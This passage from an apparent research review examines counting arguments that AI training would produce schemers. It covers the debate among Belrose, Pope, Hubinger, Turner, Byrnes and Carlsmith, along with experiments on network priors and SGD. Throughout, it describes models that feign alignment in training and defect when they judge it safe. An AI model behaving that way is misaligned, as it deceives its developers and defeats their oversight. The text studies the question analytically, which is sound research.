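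The second parody, which is about simplicity, works less well. The argument is that an overfitting network can output a constant on everything outside the training set, which is simpler than giving the right answers, so SGD should prefer to overfit. But the network still has to get the training examples right, and storing the answers to 992 addition problems as a list takes about 14,000 bits, far more than a program that adds. If simplicity means description length, the simplicity argument implies that the network will learn to add.

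Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to counting can't support that figure by itself, because showing that an argument provides no evidence only returns the odds to what they were without it. The figure also depends on positive reasons to think scheming unlikely, which the essay gives only briefly. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which would be poorly suited to the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. The first reason looks weaker for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, because each step can build on the last.

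Alex Turner, another AI researcher, read a draft of the essay and made a similar case in a retreat memo he published in March 2024. He uses the same addition example, but his objection is that the counting argument counts the wrong things. A repaired version would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, which he considers much harder than counting functions, and he warns that some arguments can't be repaired. Turner had himself written two papers that use counting to argue that AIs would tend to seek power, and he implies that those counting arguments were irrelevant too.

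Turner's conclusion is narrower than the essay's. It concerns models trained to predict text and then lightly adjusted with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of the outputs to guide further training. He thinks that scaling up this recipe won't plausibly produce a schemer, and that developers can therefore rely more on experiments with future systems. He explicitly excludes systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous. When a commenter asked about training a model for a very long time on rewards for outcomes until it learnt to pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. In the same discussion there was an estimate of 5% instead of 0.1% for Turner's recipe, and some doubt that "light" still described how companies were training their best models in early 2024.

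### Whether every count needs a measure

Defenders of counting arguments mostly accept that it is wrong to treat all functions as equally likely. Hubinger agreed that counting functions proves nothing, but replied that his own arguments had always weighted the possibilities differently. The dispute is then about how to weight them.

Steven Byrnes, in a later comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argues that counting programs and favouring simple ones amount to the same thing. Suppose that all programs have the same total length. Any bits that a program doesn't need can take either value, so a program that needs ten fewer bits has 2^10 (1,024) times as many versions. A program that adds needs fewer bits than one that memorises answers, so the count correctly predicts that networks generalise. A program that leaves its goal blank and pursues whatever random bits are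 in memory also needs fewer bits than one that spells out "helpfulness". Byrnes therefore thinks the parody fails but the argument about goals still holds.

Like Hubinger's comparison of two planners, this argument assumes that a model with almost any goal could scheme, because it understands its situation and can deceive people effectively. Byrnes accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if such scheming isn't a realistic possibility for other reasons. He also accepts that the extra computation deception requires counts against it, though perhaps only infinitesimally. Zack M. Davis, who had rated the essay +9 in a review, cut his rating to +1 in response. He said he had been assuming that networks favour programs that run quickly, not just short ones.

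Another commenter told Davis that "you always need some kind of measure" and that most goals are misaligned under every measure that seems reasonable. The second claim is much stronger than the first, and the commenter didn't list the measures or show the calculation for any of them.

Davis objected that the word "counting" adds nothing once the possibilities have unequal weights. Suppose a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible value for its chance of heads is wrong, but we can be very confident that the true value is close to 0.6. If we list 101 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and treat them as equally likely before the flips, the seven from 0.57 to 0.63 end up with more than 95% of the probability, and the other 94 share the rest.

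The coin example shows that data can outweigh a count when some candidates fit the data better than others. It is harder to choose between a schemer and an honest model that behave alike in training, because only the prior can separate them. Davis answers that the unintended alternatives are often more complicated, so a reasonable prior already makes them less likely. That may be true of bizarre rules that happen to match the training examples, but he and Byrnes disagree about whether it is true of a capable model with a simple goal and a reason to pretend.

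Davis's other objection is that the argument, particularly Yudkowsky and Soares's version about the many ways to perform well in training, proves too much. There are also many ways to perform well in training and then fail at recognising images or producing speech, yet people train networks to do both. Language models can follow instructions in languages that didn't appear in their instruction training. Davis says there are plenty of other reasons to fear superintelligent AI, but he wants its opponents to use arguments that don't also rule out most of what deep learning already does.

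Defenders can meet this objection if they have a measure under which networks are likely to learn to recognise images but unlikely to learn the intended goal. Description length could be such a measure, but they would have to show both that the intended goal has a long description and that SGD favours short programs.

### Whether people prevented the overfitting

Early attempts at training neural networks often went wrong, and people worked hard on methods to stop the networks from overfitting. One commenter on the essay replied that the success of those methods can't show it was wrong to expect overfitting. With scheming, nobody yet knows which methods work, and we may not get many attempts.

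The experiments partly support this. Caballero and colleagues used a standard penalty on large weights when they trained their networks to add, though they left out dropout, another common way to reduce overfitting. The choice of architecture also matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network (about 270,000 parameters) and a linear model (about 298,000) on the same 50,000 small images. Both fit the training set perfectly, but the neural network, whose architecture people had to invent, got 92% on the test set and the linear model got 49%.

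On the other hand, when Huang and colleagues trained one neural network with thirteen different optimisation methods, every resulting network generalised far better than the linear model. This suggests that generalisation doesn't depend on a careful choice of training method. People took a long time to discover that large networks generalise well, and they could check their progress with test scores. A schemer would also score well on such tests, so the same trial and error is less likely to prevent scheming.

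### The exchange in 2026

In May 2026, a post about counting arguments restarted the discussion with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and the probability that a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of the triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question therefore has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord.

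The post's author takes the same view of "random" goals. Describing a future AI by its goals reduces a complicated system to something people can picture, but this can distort proportions, just as a flat map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the arguments reflect how people train the systems.

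A commenter replied that the choice of description hardly matters, because friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space we might choose. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objection. In the author's example, of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, but evolution has produced legs many times. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that selects for friendliness as reliably as evolution selects for legs.

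By the end, the two agreed more than they had at the start. The commenter put the odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10^9999, then raised them to about 20% for one built on a model trained to predict text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. He said he had made up the numbers for illustration. But given those numbers, the count barely affects his final estimate, and he agreed that nearly all the work is figuring out how the details of training change the odds.

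## What should be counted: functions, parameters or programs

When Belrose and Pope argued that a count of possible functions would rule out learning to add, they gave every function the same weight. Hubinger replied in the comments on their essay that a sound counting argument never does this, and he set an exercise to show where the overfitting argument breaks down. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line, and a learner that uses the universal prior has to fit them. Someone then reasons as follows:

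1. There is only one way to implement the line.
2. A program that memorises the points can do anything at all elsewhere, so there are many ways to memorise.
3. So the memorising programs have more total weight than the line.
4. So the learner will memorise.

Hubinger read the essay as implying that the third step is wrong, but he accepts that step and rejects the first. Many different programs draw the same line, and anyone can make more by padding the shortest one with comments or other bits that do nothing.

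### Twenty-bit programs

Imagine a computer whose programs are all 20 bits long, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 programs. Suppose the line takes 8 bits to specify, and the computer detects where those bits end and ignores the rest. The other 12 bits can take any values, so 2^12 = 4,096 programs draw the line. In general, a rule that needs k of n bits has 2^(n−k) implementations.

A program that memorises the points and gives particular outputs elsewhere might need 15 bits. That leaves 5 bits to spare, so it has only 32 implementations, and the line has 128 times as many. But 128 such programs, each with different outputs elsewhere, have 128 × 32 = 4,096 implementations in total, the same number as the line. With only ten of them, a random draw from all the implementations that fit the points would give the line about 93% of the time, while with a thousand it would give a memorising program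 about 89% of the time. The total for a class depends both on how many programs it contains and on how many implementations each one has.

This count favours memorising when data are scarce and the general rule when they are plentiful. Suppose each data point takes 4 bits to store. With two points, a 15-bit memorising program uses 8 bits for storage and has 7 left to set its outputs elsewhere, so there are 2^7 = 128 such programs and the two classes tie. A third point raises the length to 19 bits. Each memorising program then has 2 implementations, so the class has 256 and the line has 16 times as many. This count therefore gives a reason to expect the threshold that Caballero and colleagues found, which counting functions did not.

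The line's share of all the programs is 4,096 out of 1,048,576, or 2^−8, which is also the weight the universal prior gives an 8-bit program. This share comes from counting all 20-bit strings equally. Hubinger derives the universal prior similarly, by assuming that each new bit the computer reads is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Belrose objected that no distribution can give every infinite string the same probability, and that a preference for short programs is a substantive assumption.

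Coin flips do define a distribution over infinite strings, in which each single string has probability zero and any particular first eight bits have probability 1/256. But Belrose is right that there is an assumption here, which is the choice to feed the flips to a computer that reads them as a program. Using the same flips to fill in a table of outputs would return us to the uniform distribution over functions, which predicts overfitting.

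### The same sum for goals

Hubinger thinks a count of this kind favours deceptive models. He granted, for the sake of argument, that the simplest objective that leads to alignment is simpler than the simplest one that leads to deception. The 20-bit computer shows how the count could still favour deceptive models.

Suppose every candidate is 20 bits long and uses the same 4 bits for predicting and planning. The intended goal takes another 6 bits, which leaves 10 free and gives 1,024 implementations. Each unintended goal takes 8 bits, which leaves 8 free and gives 256. The intended goal has four times as many implementations as any single unintended goal, but if there are 100 unintended goals, they have 25,600 implementations in total, 25 times as many as the intended goal.

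That result depends on numbers I made up for the toy computer, and small changes reverse it. With three rivals instead of 100, the intended goal has 1,024 implementations and the rivals have 768 in total. With 100 rivals, if a model needs 5 more bits to work out that it should pretend and to keep pretending, each rival has 8 implementations, and their total of 800 is still below 1,024. A commenter also pointed out, and Hubinger agreed, that Hubinger's version allows only one objective that scores well without deception, when a model might have many that track the reward very closely. If there are ten of these, each as short as the intended goal, the odds against them fall from 25:1 to 2.5:1.

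Write N for the number of unintended goals and u for the length of each, M for the number of acceptable goals and g for the length of each, and d for the extra bits that scheming takes. Then

unintended : acceptable = (N / M) × 2^(g − u − d)

The shared machinery cancels out, as it did in Hubinger's comparison of two planners. Nobody has measured any of the five quantities on the right for a real network. Because of the pointer objection, the lengths must also count only what is added to the model's existing picture of the world.

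Turner objected that symbols of this kind mostly make a vague intuition harder to criticise. Hubinger answered by comparing the formalism to a proof-checker, which can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions are true. The formula at least shows which numbers the two sides would have to agree on. It also shows that a ten-bit error in any of the lengths changes the odds about a thousandfold.

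### When counting and simplicity agree

Byrnes's claim that counting and simplicity are a single argument is easy to check on the 20-bit computer. His list of possible goals is very long and begins with "The goal is AARDVARK" and "The goal is ABACUS". The phrase "The goal is" is shorter than any entry. Suppose it takes 4 bits and the computer treats whatever 8 bits come next as the goal. Counting gives 256 possible goals with 256 implementations each, or 65,536 in all. A preference for short descriptions favors the 4-bit phrase because it leaves 16 bits free, and those bits can be filled in 2^16 ways, which is also 65,536.

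The two totals must agree, because both count the strings that begin with the same 4 bits. But not every string of random bits is a goal that would give a model a reason to scheme. If only 100 of the 256 strings are such goals, the total for schemers falls to 25,600, and we can't tell this from the short phrase.

Carlsmith warns against a related confusion, between the simplicity of a hypothesis about which model training selects and the simplicity of the model itself. If any of a thousand people in a town might be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" takes one bit of evidence to establish, and "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes several. The vaguer claim is simpler only in the sense that it was more probable to begin with. Likewise, "training selects some schemer" may be a simple hypothesis in this sense even if every schemer is a more complicated program than the honest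 model.

The distinction matters if SGD behaves like a search for the single most probable model, as Hubinger suspects. In the example with 100 unintended goals, a random draw from the fitting programs produces an unintended goal 25 times as often as the intended one. A search for the most heavily weighted function would return the intended goal every time, because that goal has 1,024 implementations and no unintended goal has more than 256. Counting and simplicity therefore give the same total weight for a class but can differ on its heaviest member. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to use the simplest member of a class as a rough estimate of the total. In this example, that estimate favors the intended goal even though the unintended goals have more total weight.

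### "Only one saint"

SGD adjusts a neural network's parameters, not a 20-bit string. Hubinger had said in a talk that there was "only one saint", meaning one model with exactly the right goal, and Turner asked how he could have meant to count parameter settings. Infinitely many parameter settings produce each function that a network can compute. For example, a ReLU neuron, the most common kind, passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so doubling all its incoming parameters and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change what the network does. Swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections doesn't change it either, and a layer of 40 neurons has about 8 × 10^47 possible orderings.

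Hubinger answered that the talk was a high-level explanation. He usually imagines counting bit strings, with a limit on computation that keeps their number finite, and tries to use the most realistic prior he can still reason about. He said he would be happy to count over the parameters of real networks, but that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do it. Turner said he held basically the same position.

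Swapping and rescaling neurons is possible for nearly every function, so these symmetries needn't favour one function over another. Unused capacity is more likely to matter. If a function needs only 30 of the 40 neurons, the parameters of the other ten can vary widely as long as those neurons don't affect the output, much like the free bits in a short program. But the size of this effect for honest and scheming models is an empirical question. One critic in the discussion said a claim to have found "more" parameter settings for schemers could easily turn out to be false.

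Belrose also suspected that Hubinger was assuming that each network implements a definite algorithm, like a circuit or a computer program, and that these algorithms can be counted separately from the networks. Belrose doesn't think there is a fact about which algorithm a network implements. If Belrose is right, neither "the program for a network's goal" nor "the length of that program" has a clear meaning.

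Defining schemers by their behaviour avoids part of this problem. A schemer that would seize power if it could must behave differently from an honest model on some possible input, even if that input never appears in training. The class of schemers is then a set of functions, and its weight is the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute one of them. Belrose would use the distribution from which engineers draw the starting parameters, and doesn't regard the result as a counting argument because it doesn't assume indifference. Hubinger said that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, though it is hard to get from such low-level properties to something like deception. Belrose asked him to produce one for scheming, but none appeared in the discussion.

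### Random parameters and simple functions

For small networks, researchers have measured how often random parameters compute each function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew parameters for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and counted how often each of the 2^128 possible functions turned up. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

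P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128)

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is extrapolation, since even their largest sample, 10 billion networks, could cover only roughly the top ten orders. But the measured part alone rules out anything close to an even distribution over functions. In an earlier question-and-answer session, Hubinger had called the match between parameter settings and functions "pretty close" to one-to-one, but for this network it is very far from that.

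The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each function's 128 outputs as a string and measured how well a standard compression method (Lempel-Ziv) could shorten it. No function with high probability had high complexity. This fits a general bound on the probability of a function f under random parameters:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b)

K̃(f) is a computable estimate of f's description length, used because nobody can compute the true length in general. The constants a and b depend on the parameter-function map, the rule that takes parameters to functions, but not on f.

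The bound holds because someone who knows the map could in principle work out the probability of every function and give the more probable ones shorter codes. A function with probability 2^−m gets a code of about m bits, and that code plus a description of the map specifies the function. So if a function can't be described in fewer than 1,000 bits, and describing the map takes 300, the code must have at least 700 bits and the function's probability can be at most about 2^−700.

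The bound requires that the map be much simpler than a typical function it produces, that there be many more parameter settings than functions, and that the number of functions be large. The map must also be nonlinear, and it mustn't mostly produce outputs that only look random, like the digits of π, because practical measures of complexity would rate these simple outputs as complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions, but call the last one perhaps the least understood.

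The result rules out some distributions over functions for a simple map, though Carlsmith suspected it was close to empty because the coding argument works for any distribution over parameters. Someone could rig a map so that half of all parameter settings compute one particular random-looking function, but its description would then have to contain that function. Describing a neural network's map takes only the architecture and instructions for running it. For the seven-input network, though, even that description may take more than the 128 bits needed to list a function's outputs, so the measurements are more informative than the theorem. Carlsmith also found them more substantive.

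Mingard and colleagues also note that the rigorous proof applies only to true description length, and only when it is large enough. The bound shows that any bias must favour simplicity, but it doesn't explain why a network has a bias at all. They therefore proved directly that a bias exists in a very small network, a single neuron with n binary inputs and no threshold. If the distribution of weights is symmetric around zero, the number of input combinations for which the neuron outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and considers the 2^n ways to choose their signs. Each choice is equally likely, and each gives a different number of 1s.

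With seven inputs, "always 0" therefore has a probability of 1/128. The seven functions that output 1 exactly once share another 1/128, or 1/896 each on average. Far more functions output 1 about half the time, but all those with the same number of 1s also share just 1/128. So the functions with very few or very many 1s, which are simple to describe, are individually much more likely.

None of this yet shows whether an honest model or a schemer is more probable. The bound sets a maximum for each function's probability, and either model could fall well below its maximum. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect the functions in a random sample to lie close to the bound on a logarithmic scale, but that scale covers 39 powers of ten, so a function can be off by a few of them and still count as close. The models in this debate might differ by a few dozen bits out of billions. The measurements also used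 random parameters, which a trained network doesn't have, so one would still have to show that SGD preserves the bias.

### Are networks like programs?

A proof that networks and programs give similar priors would let both sides carry results about programs over to networks. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, goes part of the way. The post starts from programs of one fixed length, all equally probable, and gets an exponential preference for simple ones from the "garbage bits" that can follow a short program. It then does something similar for a network with an even prior over a bounded region of parameter space. If w is a parameter setting that predicts the data well, its cost in bits is

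C(w, ε) = log₂ (volume of the whole region / volume of the settings that match w to within ε)

A Bayesian learner's total prediction error is then at most the error of w, plus a tolerance that depends on ε, plus C(w, ε). For example, if the settings that match w fill 2^−1,000 of the region, C(w, ε) is 1,000 bits, however much data the learner sees. Here volume in parameter space replaces free bits in a program. The bound also holds when new data differ from the training data, because these settings must match w on every possible input.

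It still doesn't follow that the same functions are simple to specify as networks and as programs. Bushnaq splits that question into two conjectures. The first is that a learner using programs predicts almost as well as one using networks, apart from a penalty for describing the architecture. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network. The second is the converse, that a learner using networks predicts almost as well as one using programs, which Bushnaq expects to fail in general. A family of polynomials would count as a network under the definition in *From SLT to AIT*, and it probably doesn't behave much like a set of programs. The converse might hold for transformers that write out their reasoning step by step, since these can simulate a computer with limited memory, but the post doesn't prove this.

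An earlier sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, suggested that Bayesian learning on transformers is equivalent to a form of induction over programs with limited computation, but in December 2025 its author added a note that it contained many mistakes and that a newer post had replaced it. A simpler step is also unsettled. *Some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* asks for a precise setting in which sampling uniformly from all Boolean circuits up to a certain size is like sampling from a prior that favours simple ones. Its author knows of no such result, although free bits made this easy for the 20-bit computer.

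Both of Bushnaq's conjectures concern total prediction error, so even if someone proved them, two models that predict the training data equally well could still have very different weights under the two priors.

### The choice of computer

A description length also depends on the computer that runs the program, which theorists call the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first reads a suitable interpreter, so switching from one machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. Carlsmith notes that people often ignore the choice of machine for this reason, but he isn't sure this is justified.

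Suppose that on machine A the honest model takes 100 bits and the schemer takes 90. Under the universal prior, the schemer is 2^10 = 1,024 times as probable. Machine B is the same except that it has a short built-in instruction for "do what these people intend", which cuts the honest model to 80 bits and leaves the schemer at 90. On machine B, the honest model is 1,024 times as probable. Neither model's length differs by more than 20 bits between the two machines, which is a tiny amount by the usual standards of the theory.

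Theorists can usually ignore such a constant because data soon outweigh it. If one hypothesis gives each observation twice the probability that another does, twenty observations make up for 20 bits. But an honest model and a schemer that behaves just like it in training fit the training data equally well, so no amount of that data can make up for a 20-bit difference between them.

Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by how many of the network's own parameters an algorithm uses, which avoids the choice of programming language. Parameters are at least a resource that SGD has to work with, although he doesn't say exactly how to measure their use. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures of complexity for their small network and found that they were correlated but not interchangeable. Such broad agreement between measures is little help when the difference in complexity is only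 ten or twenty bits.

Sterkenburg (2026) observes that researchers now regularly use Solomonoff induction, the idealised Bayesian method based on the universal prior, to help explain deep learning. He also discusses a conflict, identified earlier by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, between two demands on a universal predictor: that its predictions be computable, and that it do well on every computable pattern. No predictor can meet both, because for any computable predictor we can compute a sequence in which each outcome is one the predictor assigned a lower probability. Any practical version therefore needs limits, and these can matter as much as the choice of machine. *From SLT to AIT* caps the time and memory of each program, and a program that stays under the cap on one machine may exceed it on another that has to simulate the first.

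### Charging for computation

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs. A speed prior also penalises programs for the computation they use, which should count against schemers, since they have to reason about why and when to pretend. Carlsmith imagines a network that performs about 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and supposes that a schemer uses ten of them, about 0.1% of its computation, to decide to play along. By his earlier estimate, a full second copy of a concept like honesty would take up at most 0.0001% of an honest model's parameters. He would find it strange if the schemer's smaller saving in parameters mattered more than the honest model's saving in computation, so he expects the comparison to favour the honest model overall.

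Percentages of two different resources don't settle the matter by themselves, because the result depends on how many bits each step costs. Take Carlsmith's other estimate, in which the schemer's goal is at most 50 bits shorter, and his ten extra steps. Different charges for computation then give very different odds:

| Penalty for computation | Odds of schemer to honest model |
|---|---|
| None (universal prior) | 2^50 to 1 |
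| Divide the weight by the number of steps | Almost exactly 2^50 to 1 |
| 1 bit for each step | 2^40 to 1 |
| 5 bits for each step | 1 to 1 |
| 10 bits for each step | 1 to 2^50 |

Dividing by the number of steps barely affects the odds, because 10,010 steps is only 0.1% more than 10,000. A penalty of 10 bits per step completely reverses them. The term "speed prior" therefore covers some priors that favour the schemer about as strongly as the universal prior does and others that nearly rule it out. Hubinger once thought that a circuit prior, which favours small circuits, might rule out deceptive models, but later changed his mind. He says that finding a prior that reasonably rules them out seems quite out of reach.

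Ten steps may also be the wrong number. Carlsmith thinks that checking whether the time has come to defect would take more reasoning than deciding to pretend, especially if people keep setting traps. But a model might do some of this reasoning in parallel with its task, or remember its decision instead of making it again for every input.

Belrose rejects both kinds of prior for neural networks because SGD searches over the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, so it never chooses between long and short programs or between slow and fast ones. Belrose says a learner with the universal prior might well produce schemers, and takes this as a sign that the universal prior is a bad model of deep learning. Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size. The 20-bit computer is an example of such a restriction.

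Even when running time is fixed, scheming uses steps that a model could otherwise spend on the task. But this makes training more likely to find the honest model only if losing those steps lowers the score. Carlsmith thinks the effects of simpler goals and of extra reasoning could both be smaller than those of ordinary engineering choices, such as when to stop training or how much reasoning a model can write out.

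## How closely SGD matches Bayesian sampling

The frequencies that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured are for untrained networks. If SGD found each function that fits the data in proportion to its frequency, we would at least know what to estimate to get the odds of a schemer against an honest model. But if SGD strongly favors some functions for other reasons, even accurate frequencies could give the wrong forecast.

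### Two probabilities for one function

Write S for the training data and f for a function that a network might compute. P(f) is the chance that randomly drawn parameters compute f. P_B(f|S) is the chance that they compute f given that they fit S. By Bayes' rule,

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits every example in S, and 0 otherwise

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. P_SGD(f|S) is the chance that a training run on S ends at f. This chance depends partly on the rule for when to stop.

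SGD and Bayesian sampling can differ even for the single neuron from the start of this report, which computes "always 0" about nineteen times as often as AND when its parameters are random. Three training inputs, all labelled 0, rule out every function except those two, so P_B is about 95% for "always 0" and 5% for AND. When the neuron is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no tasks, every step lowers the threshold term b and no step raises w₁ or w₂. Eventually b is low enough that the neuron also outputs 0 on (1, 1), whatever the starting point, so P_SGD for "always 0" is 100%. If training instead stops at the first perfect fit, a run that starts at AND stays there, so P_SGD for AND is above zero.

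### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated both probabilities for networks trained on real but easy tasks. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons was trained on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, then tested on 100 more. They treated two networks as computing the same function if both fit the training images and gave the same answers on all 100 test images, which leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

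To estimate P_SGD, they drew random starting weights, trained the network until it first got every training image right, and recorded its 100 answers. They did this a million times. The estimate for each function is the share of runs that produced its list of answers.

Mingard and colleagues estimated P_B with a Gaussian process. They couldn't draw random weights and keep the networks that fit, because practically none would fit 10,000 images. As a network's layers get wider, the outputs of randomly drawn networks on any fixed set of images approach a joint bell-curve distribution. Once the outputs on the training images are known, a formula gives the updated distribution of outputs on the test images. They drew a million sets of test outputs from this updated distribution and converted positive outputs to 1 and the rest to 0.

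The two samples matched closely. They shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under Bayesian sampling. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each. The two probability estimates for a shared function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function that fits the training images has a probability of about 10^−30. More than half of all possible functions get between 47 and 53 test images wrong, but the average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

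Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. The match was fairly good on a small set of radar measurements. They concluded that networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, which acts through the prior P(f), and that SGD's own biases are a second-order effect.

### The differences that remained

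Second-order effects can still matter to someone who builds networks. When Mingard and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the average error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches lowered their error to 2.14%. With squared error as the loss, larger batches helped instead. Four variants of SGD fell into two pairs, and the two pairs had noticeably different distributions. P_B is the same in all these cases, so it can't explain any of the differences.

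They also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. Functions that together made up about a third of the probability under SGD did not appear in ten million samples from the kernel.

The match was much worse with 20% of the training labels randomised. The average error on 50 test images was then 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions in both samples still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the probability under SGD. About three quarters of the training runs therefore ended at functions that the Bayesian sample didn't contain.

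Mingard and colleagues' possible explanation is that, with clean labels, a few functions are so much more probable than the rest that training finds them despite other influences. Random labels flatten the distribution, so those influences have more effect on which function training finds. If this is right, P_B should predict SGD well when the prior odds between two kinds of model are extremely large and poorly when they are modest. A schemer with an advantage of 2^100 in the prior might keep most of it under SGD, but if the advantage were ten to one, the batch size could matter more.

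### Why a search might resemble sampling

Mingard and colleagues say they wouldn't expect an arbitrary learning method to behave like random sampling, but they give a heuristic argument for why gradient descent on neural networks might. Each function has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If one function takes up vastly more of parameter space than another, its basin is probably larger too. They compare this with the evolution of RNA molecules, where mutation and selection tend to reach a shape about as often as random sequences fold into it. Evolution finds the common shapes first, and most of these training runs likewise stopped at the first function that fit.

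A second argument, from physics, is that adding random noise of equal strength in every direction to each step of gradient descent makes the distribution of parameters approach the Bayesian posterior in the long run. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Scherlis and Belrose point out that this would take unrealistically long for deep networks. The noise in ordinary SGD is also stronger in directions where the loss is steeper, so SGD wouldn't settle into the posterior even with unlimited time. They think it is "likely false" that training real networks samples from the posterior. They endorse the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's share of the starting distribution, even if SGD samples unevenly within that region.

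The effect of noise also depends on training time. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which gives a Bayesian account of how a copying mechanism emerges in attention networks, warns that it matters whether noise goes to zero before or after time goes to infinity. Gradient descent without noise can stay forever in the first state it settles into, but with any noise and unlimited time it would eventually escape. The posterior with vanishing noise describes the learner that escapes, so it can give the wrong answer for one that got stuck.

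### Replacing SGD with guesses

A more direct test is guess-and-check training, which uses no gradients and instead draws complete sets of weights at random until one fits the training data. The result is an exact sample from P_B for the actual network, with no need to assume infinite width. The difficulty is that the number of draws needed can rise steeply with the number of training examples. Guessing between two classes by coin flip fits 16 examples once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 examples once in about 4 billion.

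Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, ran this test on small image tasks and compared the results with SGD. Among networks with similar normalised training loss, those found by guessing and those trained by SGD had similar test errors. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that Huang and colleagues' explanation by volume accounts for most of the generalisation and SGD's own bias is secondary.

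Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is almost zero as soon as a network classifies every training example correctly. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and SGD stalls with some examples barely on the right side of the boundary between the classes. On a task with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With the standard method, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guessing didn't benefit, because rescaling a layer of these networks rescales the outputs without changing which class the network predicts.

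Peleg and Hein then started SGD from networks that guessing had found. These already fit all the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. None of the guessing experiments used more than 32 training images. At least with this little data, SGD moves away from the typical fitting network towards an unusually good one. Wider networks did better under SGD and about the same under guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks did worse under guessing and sometimes under SGD too, which they attribute to the architecture.

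*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess-and-check can fail where gradient descent works. It studies a simplified problem in which a chain of multiplied matrices has to reproduce a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. The table has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate all of it. As the matrices get wider, guess-and-check becomes no better than ignoring the data. In the version without nonlinear functions between the matrices, this happens because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so the measured part of the table gives no information about the rest. Gradient descent from small starting weights does recover the table. P_B and P_SGD therefore differ completely in this problem, in the same limit of great width where a Gaussian process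 describes P_B best.

Alexander and colleagues also proved that adding depth makes guessing better, and eventually perfect, when the model has no nonlinear functions and the product of its matrices has a fixed overall size. A long product of random matrices tends to have one dominant pattern, which suits a low-rank table. Depth also helped in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), where a small network learned to separate points on a spiral. Peleg and Hein saw the reverse in image networks, so the effect of architecture varies between tasks.

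### More data narrows the gap

The amount of data may explain much of the conflict. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared random sampling with SGD on up to 600 training images in ten classes, far more than guessing could handle. They could do this because each weight in their networks was either +1 or −1 and they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics.

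The algorithm walks through the possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate g of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a move from one combination to another with probability

min(1, g(old) / g(new))

and raises the estimate for the combination it is in. Common combinations therefore become harder to enter, until the walk visits all of them about equally often. The values of g that produce this even spread show how common each combination is. The longest of these runs took 645 hours.

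The table gives the average test accuracy for handwritten digits with the basic network, which had about 76,000 weights. The last column covers all six combinations of three networks and two data sets.

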